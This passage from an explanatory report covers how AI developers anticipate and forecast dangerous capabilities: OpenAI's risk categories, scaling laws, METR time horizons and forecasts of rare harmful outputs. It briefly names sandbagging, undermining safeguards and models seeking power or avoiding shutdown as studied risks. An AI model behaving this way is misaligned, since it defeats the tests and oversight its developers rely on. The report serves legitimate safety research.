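The second list includes some potentially serious risks. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, but it says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are on the list partly because they could compromise the tests and protections OpenAI relies on for other risks. Because OpenAI requires tracked risks to be measurable, a serious danger may get less protection until someone knows how to test for it. OpenAI's remedy is to promote a Research Category to a Tracked Category once the science has matured. Some Research Categories already carry consequences. For example, if a model has reached a threshold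 in a Tracked Category and has also shown that it can undermine safeguards, OpenAI requires the safety argument for that model to hold up against that ability.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four risks, and the top risk level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In 2025 OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit the framework's new definition of severe harm, and moved it to the company's rules on model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

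A year later, the *Frontier Governance Framework* covered the subject again as "harmful manipulation". It sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI still describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. The company also kept its own framework as "the foundation" of its approach, so it now uses two slightly different lists of severe risks.

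As the first section described, Google DeepMind's researchers prioritise risks whose enabling capabilities they can foresee. Their rule considers how a capability might arise, while most of OpenAI's criteria concern the harm that would follow. Under both approaches, a danger is more likely to qualify if someone can already describe it in detail. This makes sense for engineers who have to build a safeguard, but both approaches can exclude a danger whose mechanism is unclear.

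OpenAI says its five criteria were partly inspired by Meta's Frontier AI Framework. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Meta also ties capability thresholds to general scenarios of harm and assesses benefits alongside risks. They object that such thresholds, at both Meta and OpenAI, often leave out factors outside the model, such as who is attacking and how well the targets can defend themselves.

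They also argue that many companies' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and tends to do, and pay less attention to the tools, permissions and connections it will have in use. In AISI's hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5, a threat model that listed only the model's skills would have missed the open internet connection, which was the easiest condition to change.

### Objections to studying harms in advance

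Philosophers use the term "anticipatory ethics" for the attempt to find a new technology's ethical problems early and shape the technology accordingly. It has had critics since at least the 2000s, when it was applied to nanotechnology.

Some critics object that speculation about powerful AI helps the companies that sell it. A researcher who asks what a superhuman AI hacker would do to the banking system has to treat such a hacker as possible, and the companies want investors to believe the same thing. Lazar replies that researchers can make conditional claims without endorsing the hype. For example, they can argue that reliable AI agents, if developed, will probably concentrate more power in large technology platforms, without predicting that agents will become reliable. He adds that rapid progress sometimes makes an accurate description sound exaggerated.

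This defence works better for a philosopher than for a developer. A company that warns its next model may be dangerous also implies that the model is powerful, however conditional the warning is. Outsiders can't easily tell from the wording alone whether the warning is sincere or just serves the company's interests, but they can look at whether the company gave something up because of it, for instance by delaying a release.

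A second complaint is that future risks draw attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Lazar answers that attention is not a fixed quantity, and that whether one cause takes support from another is an empirical question. He also thinks future harms may be more serious, which nobody can know without studying them. DeepMind's 2021 survey supports him slightly, because it covered both stereotypes and malware. But a company's staff time is more limited than public attention, and OpenAI's five criteria exclude most of the survey's risks. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms that don't meet the criteria. Whether present harms are neglected therefore depends on how well the company funds that other work, which its framework doesn't settle.

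Lazar accepts part of another criticism, that anticipatory ethics dwells too much on the worst outcomes. If AI changes society deeply without ending it, people will need guidance that research on extinction can't provide.

The objection that the evidence is weak is harder to answer, because people have a poor record of predicting technology's effects. Early writers about the internet overstated how much recommendation software would trap people in echo chambers, and later writers overstated how much targeted advertising would control them. Lazar attributes such errors to technological determinism, the belief that one can predict a technology's effects from its design without considering the people and institutions around it.

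His solution is to stay within a "technological horizon". Researchers should consider only plausible extensions of existing AI systems, in a society much like the present one, and ask which features of those systems would make particular harms or benefits more likely. They do not need to predict how everything will turn out. A threat model fits this advice fairly well, since it examines one path to harm and one ability that AI systems do not yet have.

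Lazar cites research on discrimination by machine learning as a success. Researchers showed early that careless use of these systems would disadvantage minorities, proposed remedies, and argued against using systems that nobody could repair. The harm so far has been smaller than a reader of that research might have feared, and Lazar gives the researchers much of the credit. He may well be right, but he does not compare places where people heeded the warnings with places where they did not, so it is hard to rule out that the early fears were excessive.

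Researchers disagree about how far ahead detailed ethical work on AI is feasible. Lazar thinks it is feasible for AI that would transform nearly every sector of society, because such AI will probably resemble current systems, come from the same companies and arrive in a broadly stable world. Someone who rejects those assumptions should conclude that such work is not yet feasible. DeepMind's researchers set a nearer limit in 2021 by excluding capabilities several step changes away. This kept their claims well supported, but it left out some of the risks that concerned developers five years later.

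### Risks nobody has thought of

All five steps depend on someone thinking of the right risk. OpenAI recognised this in the first version of its framework, from December 2023. It made "seeking out unknown-unknowns" one of the framework's five elements and promised to search continually for new categories of catastrophic risk (OpenAI, 2023). It called its list of four tracked risks "almost certainly not exhaustive". The four were meant as tripwires. Any catastrophe the company could reasonably envision would require at least one of them, so watching them might give warning even if the details came as a surprise.

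OpenAI's promise to search for unknown risks became less prominent in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The introduction describes four main activities, none of which is a search for unknown risks. OpenAI instead assesses risks through a "holistic" process and reviews its Tracked Categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information". This process could in principle find the same dangers, but it does not include a separate search for them.

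The Research Categories are the clearest sign of what changed on the list. Three of the five came from splitting up or demoting older categories. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication had been part of "model autonomy", while nuclear and radiological threats had shared a category with chemical and biological ones. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards look more like additions, although the 2023 version already included tests for deception in its persuasion category. It is unclear whether the promised search led to either of them, and researchers had for years been writing about AI systems that deceive their overseers. OpenAI's public contest for overlooked risks also mostly turned up a danger already on its list.

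In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, as its models approached or crossed thresholds that it had largely drawn up in 2023. The new version could specify who looks for risks outside the existing categories. OpenAI (2025) made its Preparedness team responsible for identifying catastrophic risks. A disputed reorganisation in July 2026 divided the work by subject, and since then nobody has been clearly responsible for risks that fit none of the subjects.

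Ziosi and colleagues list unknown risks among their field's open problems and classify them as a challenge to established risk management itself. They regard the neglect of tools and permissions as a failure of implementation. Companies could start correcting that neglect with methods they already have, but unknown risks still need research.

A developer can partly prepare for dangers it has not foreseen. OpenAI's incident plan takes in reports from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press, so the company can respond to events nobody predicted. But the plan starts only after someone notices a problem. It can limit repairable harms, and it may come too late for the irremediable ones specified in OpenAI's criteria.

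## Forecasting capabilities from measured trends

After using a threat model to identify an ability that AI models still lack, a developer needs to estimate when they will have it. The usual method is to measure how models have improved and extend the trend. This works very well for a model's average error when it predicts text, but much less well for the abilities that worry people.

### Scaling laws

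Developers train a language model by making it predict the next token in a huge body of text, over and over. The model's loss measures how far off those predictions are on average, so lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula relating a model's performance to the computing power, data or parameters used to train it. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model.) With computing power alone, the formula is:

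L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

- L(C) is the loss of a model trained with an amount of computing C.
- E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of computing would remove. Text is partly unpredictable, and nobody can be sure which word follows "My favourite colour is".
- A·C^(−a) is the reducible part. A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as C grows.

Researchers train several small models, find the values of E, A and a that best fit their losses, and use the formula to predict the loss of a large one.

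Suppose the reducible part of the loss is 0.80 for one model and 0.64 for another trained with ten times the compute. Each tenfold increase then multiplies the reducible part by 0.8, so the exponent a is about 0.097. With a thousand times the first model's compute, the reducible part should fall to 0.80 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41, which is just over half its original value. If E is 1.70, the total loss falls from 2.50 to 2.11, a drop of only about a sixth.

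OpenAI used this kind of formula to predict the loss of GPT-4, the model it released in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the curve to models trained by the same method with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the large run started, without using any partial results. The prediction was highly accurate when tested on internal computer code that was not in the training data. OpenAI did this mainly because a run of that size costs too much to tune by trial and error.

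Loss also depends on how the developer splits compute between model size and training text. A widely used formula from 2022 has a term for each: L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than would minimize loss under this formula, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards, and raw compute then overstates how good the model is. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by calculating the least compute that could have reached the same loss.

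Better algorithms let newer models reach a given loss with less compute than older ones. Forecasters therefore compare models from different years by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms.

### From loss to a dangerous ability

Loss is easy to predict for two reasons that don't apply to hacking ability. It is an average over an enormous number of guesses, so luck mostly cancels out. Even a tiny model has a loss, which lets cheap experiments produce useful data. But every small model scores zero at breaking into a power company's network, so forecasters have no trend to extrapolate.

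Loss also averages a model's performance over all kinds of text. A model can lower it by getting better at grammar, recipes or football results, and only a small share of the text concerns software flaws. A forecast that the loss will reach 2.11 therefore does not show what the model will be able to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this among the main gaps in the evidence, noting that even developers often find it hard to predict how and why models acquire new capabilities.

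In the two-step method, the forecaster first predicts loss from compute, then predicts a task score from loss. The second step uses an S-shaped curve because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. To continue the example, suppose models with losses of 2.50, 2.34 and 2.21 find 5%, 12% and 23% of the flaws in a set of test programs. An S-curve through those points gives a forecast of about 35% at a loss of 2.11, the predicted loss for a model trained with a thousand times the compute of the smallest.

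Predicting loss from compute is usually more reliable than predicting task performance from loss. The second prediction can fail because two models with the same loss may have learned from different mixtures of text and so have different skills. Training after the main run can also change what a model does without changing its loss much. The method still needs a few models that score above zero on the task.

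*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes a 2024 study of fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of a particular task. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. Using only small models, they predicted whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times more compute. This range is much shorter than that of OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss, which spanned a compute gap of up to 10,000 times.

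### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In 2022 researchers working with BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, noticed that some scores stayed flat as models grew and then jumped. People began to call abilities that appear this way "emergent". If dangerous abilities behave this way, extending a trend will give no warning of them.

According to Pimpale and colleagues' review of earlier work, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score models. A jump on one measure can be a smooth rise on another. For example, a cyberattack might have ten steps that must all succeed. If a model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole attack about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it completes 11% of attacks, at 90% it completes 35%, and at 95% it completes 60%. Steady progress on single steps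 therefore appears on a chart of completed attacks as a long stretch near zero followed by a steep climb.

This explains how a jump can arise without any sudden change in the model, but the jump in danger is still real. For a hospital under attack, it matters whether the attacker gets all the way in, so completed attacks are the right measure of harm even if single steps are better for forecasting. A developer can use both measures. For example, AISI records the average number of steps a model completes in its simulated attacks and how often the model takes over the whole network.

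Finding a smooth measure before the jump is the harder problem. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) calls for designing evaluations whose scores change predictably with scale. Such evaluations would help, but they could also steer developers towards abilities that are easy to score in small pieces.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), published in September, describes forecasts of when an ability will appear during a training run. The forecasts passed three blind tests, but the paper gives two reasons why this doesn't yet show that the method works for frontier models. The method relied on a known precursor to the ability, an earlier change inside the model that researchers could watch for, and no one has found one for most abilities of concern. A frontier developer also trains each large model only once, so it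 has no comparison run in which the ability never appeared and can't tell how often the method would raise a false alarm. The paper suggests building a library of runs in which researchers deliberately block an ability, for example by removing the training material it depends on.

### Laws fitted across public models

Few outsiders can afford to train a series of models, and most developers no longer publish how much compute they use. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, worked around this by studying existing models. Their method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the single combination of columns that best accounts for the differences between models. The resulting number explains about 80%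 of the variation, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. An S-curve converts this number into a predicted score on any benchmark.

Forecasters using this method must test a new family of models on several benchmarks before they can predict anything about it. Within a known family they can predict from compute, but this ignores the better algorithms of later families, so it tends to underestimate progress. The remaining 20% of the variation also matters, because it could include differences in a narrow skill such as designing a pathogen. Another 2024 study, by David Owen, found that forecasters could predict average performance across many BIG-Bench tasks but not performance on individual tasks.

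Pimpale and colleagues, who worked at Apollo Research and the research training programme MATS, adapted the approach to the best models of each date. They compared six methods by backtesting, which means fitting a method to earlier models and checking it against later ones. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, predicted the second group from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. Predicting scores on six benchmarks directly from compute gave a typical error of about 12 percentage points. The best method went from release date to the general score described above and then to the benchmark, and its typical error was about 8 points. Using Elo ratings in place of the general score gave an error of 9.5 points. (Elo ratings come from chess. Here they rank models by which of two answers people prefer.)

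A date predicts better than compute, probably because it reflects both larger training runs and better algorithms. But some of the test periods were only two months long, so the backtest gives little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

### Apollo's forecasts and what followed

In February 2025 the same researchers published forecasts for three benchmarks of AI agents. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix real software bugs, Cybench consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and RE-Bench measures research engineering in machine learning on a scale where a human expert scores 1.

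| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple set-up | Forecast for January 2026, best public set-ups | Forecast date for a high score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

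The dates in the last column assume the best public set-ups for the first two benchmarks and ordinary ones for RE-Bench.

The two columns for January 2026 differ because of elicitation, which means getting the most out of a model through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or extra computing time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one. With weaker elicitation, the forecast date for a score of 90% on that benchmark is almost two years later, in January 2028. A company that puts little effort into elicitation could therefore expect its models to reach that score almost two years later than they will.

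Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, "essentially saturates" Cybench. The model appeared eight months before the central forecast for a 90% score, at the early edge of the 95% interval. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress could be faster than they forecast, because they fitted their curves almost entirely to models that improved through larger training runs, just as developers were starting to train models to reason at length before answering.

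### Capability indices

The best models eventually score near the maximum on any single benchmark, and then forecasters can't tell them apart and the trend appears to stop. A capability index combines many benchmarks into a single score so that forecasters can follow progress over years. It works a little like comparing pupils from different years who never all sat the same exam. If the classes of 2024 and 2025 share one exam, and the classes of 2025 and 2026 share another, a statistician can estimate how hard each exam was and put all three classes on one scale.

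Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the best-known index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scores 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but on the software version it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. A developer worried about one kind of harm would do better to track the score for the relevant subject than the overall score.

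The slope of an index gives a rate of progress. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that Epoch puts the rise at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Companies now use such slopes to look for signs that AI is speeding up its own development. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) that METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, found Anthropic's version rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

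### Time horizons

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a unit that is easier to picture than an index point. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. An agent with a two-hour horizon is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

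METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each AI agent six attempts at every task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here slopes downward, to show how success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is:

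p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

METR plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend, which gives a doubling time. It also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, but both fit the data through March 2025 much worse. An S-curve that levels off is hard to test because its early part looks like an exponential.

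The first published estimate of the doubling time, from March 2025, was about seven months. METR (2026) re-estimated it in January after increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228.

| Models included in the trend | Doubling time with the 2025 tasks | Doubling time with the January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, reusing the old estimates for models before 2023 |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
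| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimated trend depends heavily on the starting date and the choice of tasks. The new tasks raised the estimated horizon of GPT-5 by 55%, to 214 minutes, and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Together, these changes made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. In March it corrected a further statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

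METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week. At that pace horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original doubling time of seven months.

A well-informed forecaster underestimated the change. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she allowed for a recent speed-up and guessed 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software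 much too conservative. By November the horizon had reached a working week, which is near the top of her range or beyond it, though METR had by then added longer tasks.

### What is wrong with the measure

The longest horizons are the least certain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its January tasks. Of the 31 tasks in that set estimated to take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five, and it used estimates for the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) explains that when a model solves some of the hardest tasks available, METR can no longer put a firm upper limit on the model's ability. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66. An interval that wide makes it hard to tell from a single new model whether progress has sped up. METR acknowledged the problem in its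 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that measuring them is becoming more difficult.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people from its own circle. METR accepts much of the first point. Its tasks are self-contained, a computer can mark nearly all of them, mistakes rarely carry a penalty, and few tasks involve other people. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges their work as a whole. METR also says its times are closer to those of a new employee than to those of someone who knows the project.

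The second point matters less for forecasting than for measuring individual horizons. If METR's sample took twice as long as better-chosen experts would have, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time is the same. The trend is wrong only if the proportional error grows with task length. That could well be happening, since the longest tasks have estimated rather than measured times.

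*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as a forecast of AI capability milestones but became an audit of the data, because its author concluded that the evidence could not support the forecast. The paper argues that a forecast date is meaningful only if the target is precise, the observations are comparable over time, and the stated uncertainty includes changes in the measuring instrument. METR's revisions show why the last condition is hard to meet. METR's confidence intervals describe what might happen with a fresh set of tasks, but not how the kind of task might change from one version to the next.

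### Benchmark tasks and real work

By late 2026 companies had begun to publish figures on real work that forecasters could compare with benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks inside the company on their own. Between March and October their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These figures suggest a 50% horizon of perhaps two hours, much shorter than a working week.

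In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the 80% success horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from capability indices are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam argues that the gap is widening and that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the benchmarks imply. A widening gap matters more to a forecaster than a constant one, which would leave the slope of the trend correct.

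A rough calculation suggests that this can be true even though OpenAI's success rates improved so much. It treats OpenAI's two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fits the curve given above to each month's pair of figures. The 50% horizon rises from about 55 minutes in March to about 2 hours 20 minutes in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 17. Agents became much better at long tasks but still failed at a fair number of short ones. However, two points are very few for fitting a curve, and iXBT notes OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, which could make progress look slower than it was.

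If the pattern is real, the threat determines which time horizon matters. Someone attacking a network can try many times and needs only one success, so the relevant horizon is the one measured at a 50% success rate, or even lower. A company that wants agents to run its research unattended needs them to be reliable, so it should look at the horizon for a higher success rate.

A high index score doesn't guarantee good work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index.

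### A jump seven months ahead of trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a leap in hacking ability. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber tests. In June, Epoch AI tried to settle the question by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and fitting a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A forecaster extending the trend would have expected a model this good around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

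Two things had hidden the difference. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Many older benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so a much better model could gain only a few points on them. The gap became clear on newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, where a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

Epoch found no such clear jump in the ability to discover flaws, because every benchmark for it was already too easy. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked software project, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised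 four false alarms.

Epoch drew its trend line after Mythos Preview came out, using some benchmarks that did not exist a year earlier, so the result measures how surprising the model looks in hindsight, not how far a published forecast missed. Still, a developer that had planned to have its safeguards ready just in time for the trend would have been about seven months late, which is why a forecast needs a safety margin.

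### From a benchmark score to actual harm

Threat models describe a person using AI to do damage they could not have done without it, which a cyber benchmark doesn't directly measure. Researchers call this added ability uplift, and the most direct way to measure it is to compare people who are given the model with people who aren't. Such studies can take months, and new models come out faster than that.

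*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (March 2026) proposes a way to estimate a new model's uplift as soon as its benchmark scores come out. Researchers would use existing uplift studies of older models to fit a formula of the form U ≈ β₁·BM₁ + β₂·BM₂ + … + βₙ·BMₙ, where U is the uplift, each BM is a model's score on a public benchmark, and each β is a weight learned from those studies. According to the paper, the useful benchmarks will probably differ by threat, so those that predict help with biology may not predict help with hacking.

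The idea is sensible, but there is little data. A formula with five benchmarks has five weights, and estimating each one reliably takes several studies. A straight-line formula would also miss a sudden rise, such as the one in the ten-step attack. For now, the proposal is probably more useful for deciding which model to study next than for replacing the study.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

Some forecasts concern a model that already exists. A developer might test a model with a thousand prompts before release, and people might then send it billions. If the model gives dangerous instructions once in a million prompts, the test will almost certainly miss it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere developed to estimate such risks.

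A model that refuses a prompt 9,999 times may comply on the 10,000th. Jones and colleagues call the chance that it complies the prompt's elicitation probability. Researchers can estimate this by repeating the prompt or, for a specific answer, by reading the probability directly from the model. A model may refuse two prompts in an ordinary test even though its chance of complying is one in a hundred for the first and one in a billion for the second.

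Most of the risk comes from the few worst prompts, whose elicitation probabilities follow a pattern. Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10^4, and the worst in a thousand has 1 in 10^3. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it will be 2.25 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1.69 for the worst in 100,000, which is a probability of roughly 2%. The formula has the same shape as the reducible part of a scaling law, with the number of prompts in place of compute. Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten highest scores in the test, because only the extreme prompts follow the pattern.

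The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, some of which started from only 100 prompts, 72% were. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true probability could be one in a hundred when the forecast is one in a thousand. But the method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they give the developer false confidence.

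A model can also be unsafe even if no single prompt is likely to produce a dangerous answer. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance that at least one will is about 63%. The researchers also forecast this combined risk, again more accurately than with the simpler method.

Jones and colleagues also tried the method on misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about what it would do. The forecasts of its worst answers were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They say a model's answers to such questions might not match what it would do as an agent.

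Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold, but going from a thousand test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold. They also assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, which is reasonable for ordinary customers, whose future questions resemble their past ones. But an attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next prompt, so the true risk could be much higher than the forecast. They suggest repeating the calculation on real traffic after release, which would let a developer see the highest probabilities of a dangerous answer rising and step in before the first one occurs.

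## Forecasting with expert judgement and scenarios

Trend methods need a series of measurements relevant to the danger, and often there isn't one. For example, there is no record of AI-assisted epidemics to extrapolate from. A developer that still wants to prepare has to ask experts for their best estimates or write out in detail how events might unfold.

Judgement also matters when the harm depends on what people do with a capability. To turn a model's advice on virology into an outbreak, someone has to want to cause one, obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and avoid getting caught. Test scores measure almost none of this. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to fill the gap by combining case histories, expert estimates and reference classes, which are groups of similar past events whose frequency serves as a starting estimate.

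Even a good trend can mislead if its causes change. Human researchers have driven most of the progress measured so far. If AI systems took over the research, the rate of progress could change, and past data can't show by how much. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 455* that fully automated AI research would lead into a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future".

### How to ask experts for a forecast

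When a room of experts is asked what they expect, the answers are usually vague and the first speaker influences the rest. Structured elicitation is a procedure for avoiding both problems. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a good example. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site was running a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, asked 77 people to predict the result before anyone knew it.

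The first step is to write a precise question. "Will AI help amateurs make viruses?" is too vague to score, so the institute asked what percentage of novices would complete three particular laboratory tasks, with and without AI. The question also needs a resolution rule, which specifies in advance what evidence will settle it, in this case the results of the trial.

Each forecaster then makes an estimate alone, so that the first estimates are independent. They compare numbers and reasons only afterwards, and can then revise. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, having seen the trial's result and each other's forecasts. Their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak fell into a much narrower range. This doesn't prove the new estimates were better, since a group can also agree on a wrong estimate.

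The organisers then combine the estimates, often by taking the median. If five people put a risk at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 40%, the mean is about 10% and the median is 3%. The median stops one extreme answer from dominating. But the person who said 40% may know something the others don't, which is a good reason to hold the discussion before combining the estimates.

Combining estimates helps because individual experts are erratic. *Short-term leprosy forecasting from an expert opinion survey* found that individual experts gave overly narrow ranges and occasionally forecast badly, while the group did about as well as statistical models. Practice also helps when forecasters learn whether they were right, which happens daily in weather forecasting but may take a lifetime for someone forecasting epidemics. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19* notes that weather forecasters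 are particularly well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. In one informal poll, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that they would have called themselves 1,100% more productive, which means the same thing. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The actual speed-ups at the two companies may differ, but probably not by that much.

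### Scoring a forecast

The last step is to score the forecast once the answer is known. The Brier rule does this for yes-or-no questions:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, ran its model of AI progress using founder Daniel Kokotajlo's settings. The model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from METR's estimates at Anthropic that the speed-up had reached 1.7 times. If they are right, a 4% forecast has a Brier score (0 is best, 1 is worst) of (0.04 − 1)², or about 0.92, compared with 0.0016 if the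 speed-up had stayed below 1.7 times.

One bad score doesn't discredit a forecaster, since events with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25. An average score over many questions is better evidence of skill. The outcome is also uncertain here, because METR's range for the total speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times.

The rule is useful mainly because it rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance but reports 10% to avoid sounding alarmist. Given the forecaster's own beliefs, the expected score is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. Reporting 30% gives 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, which is the lowest, and therefore best, expected score possible.

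### The 2025 study of biological risk

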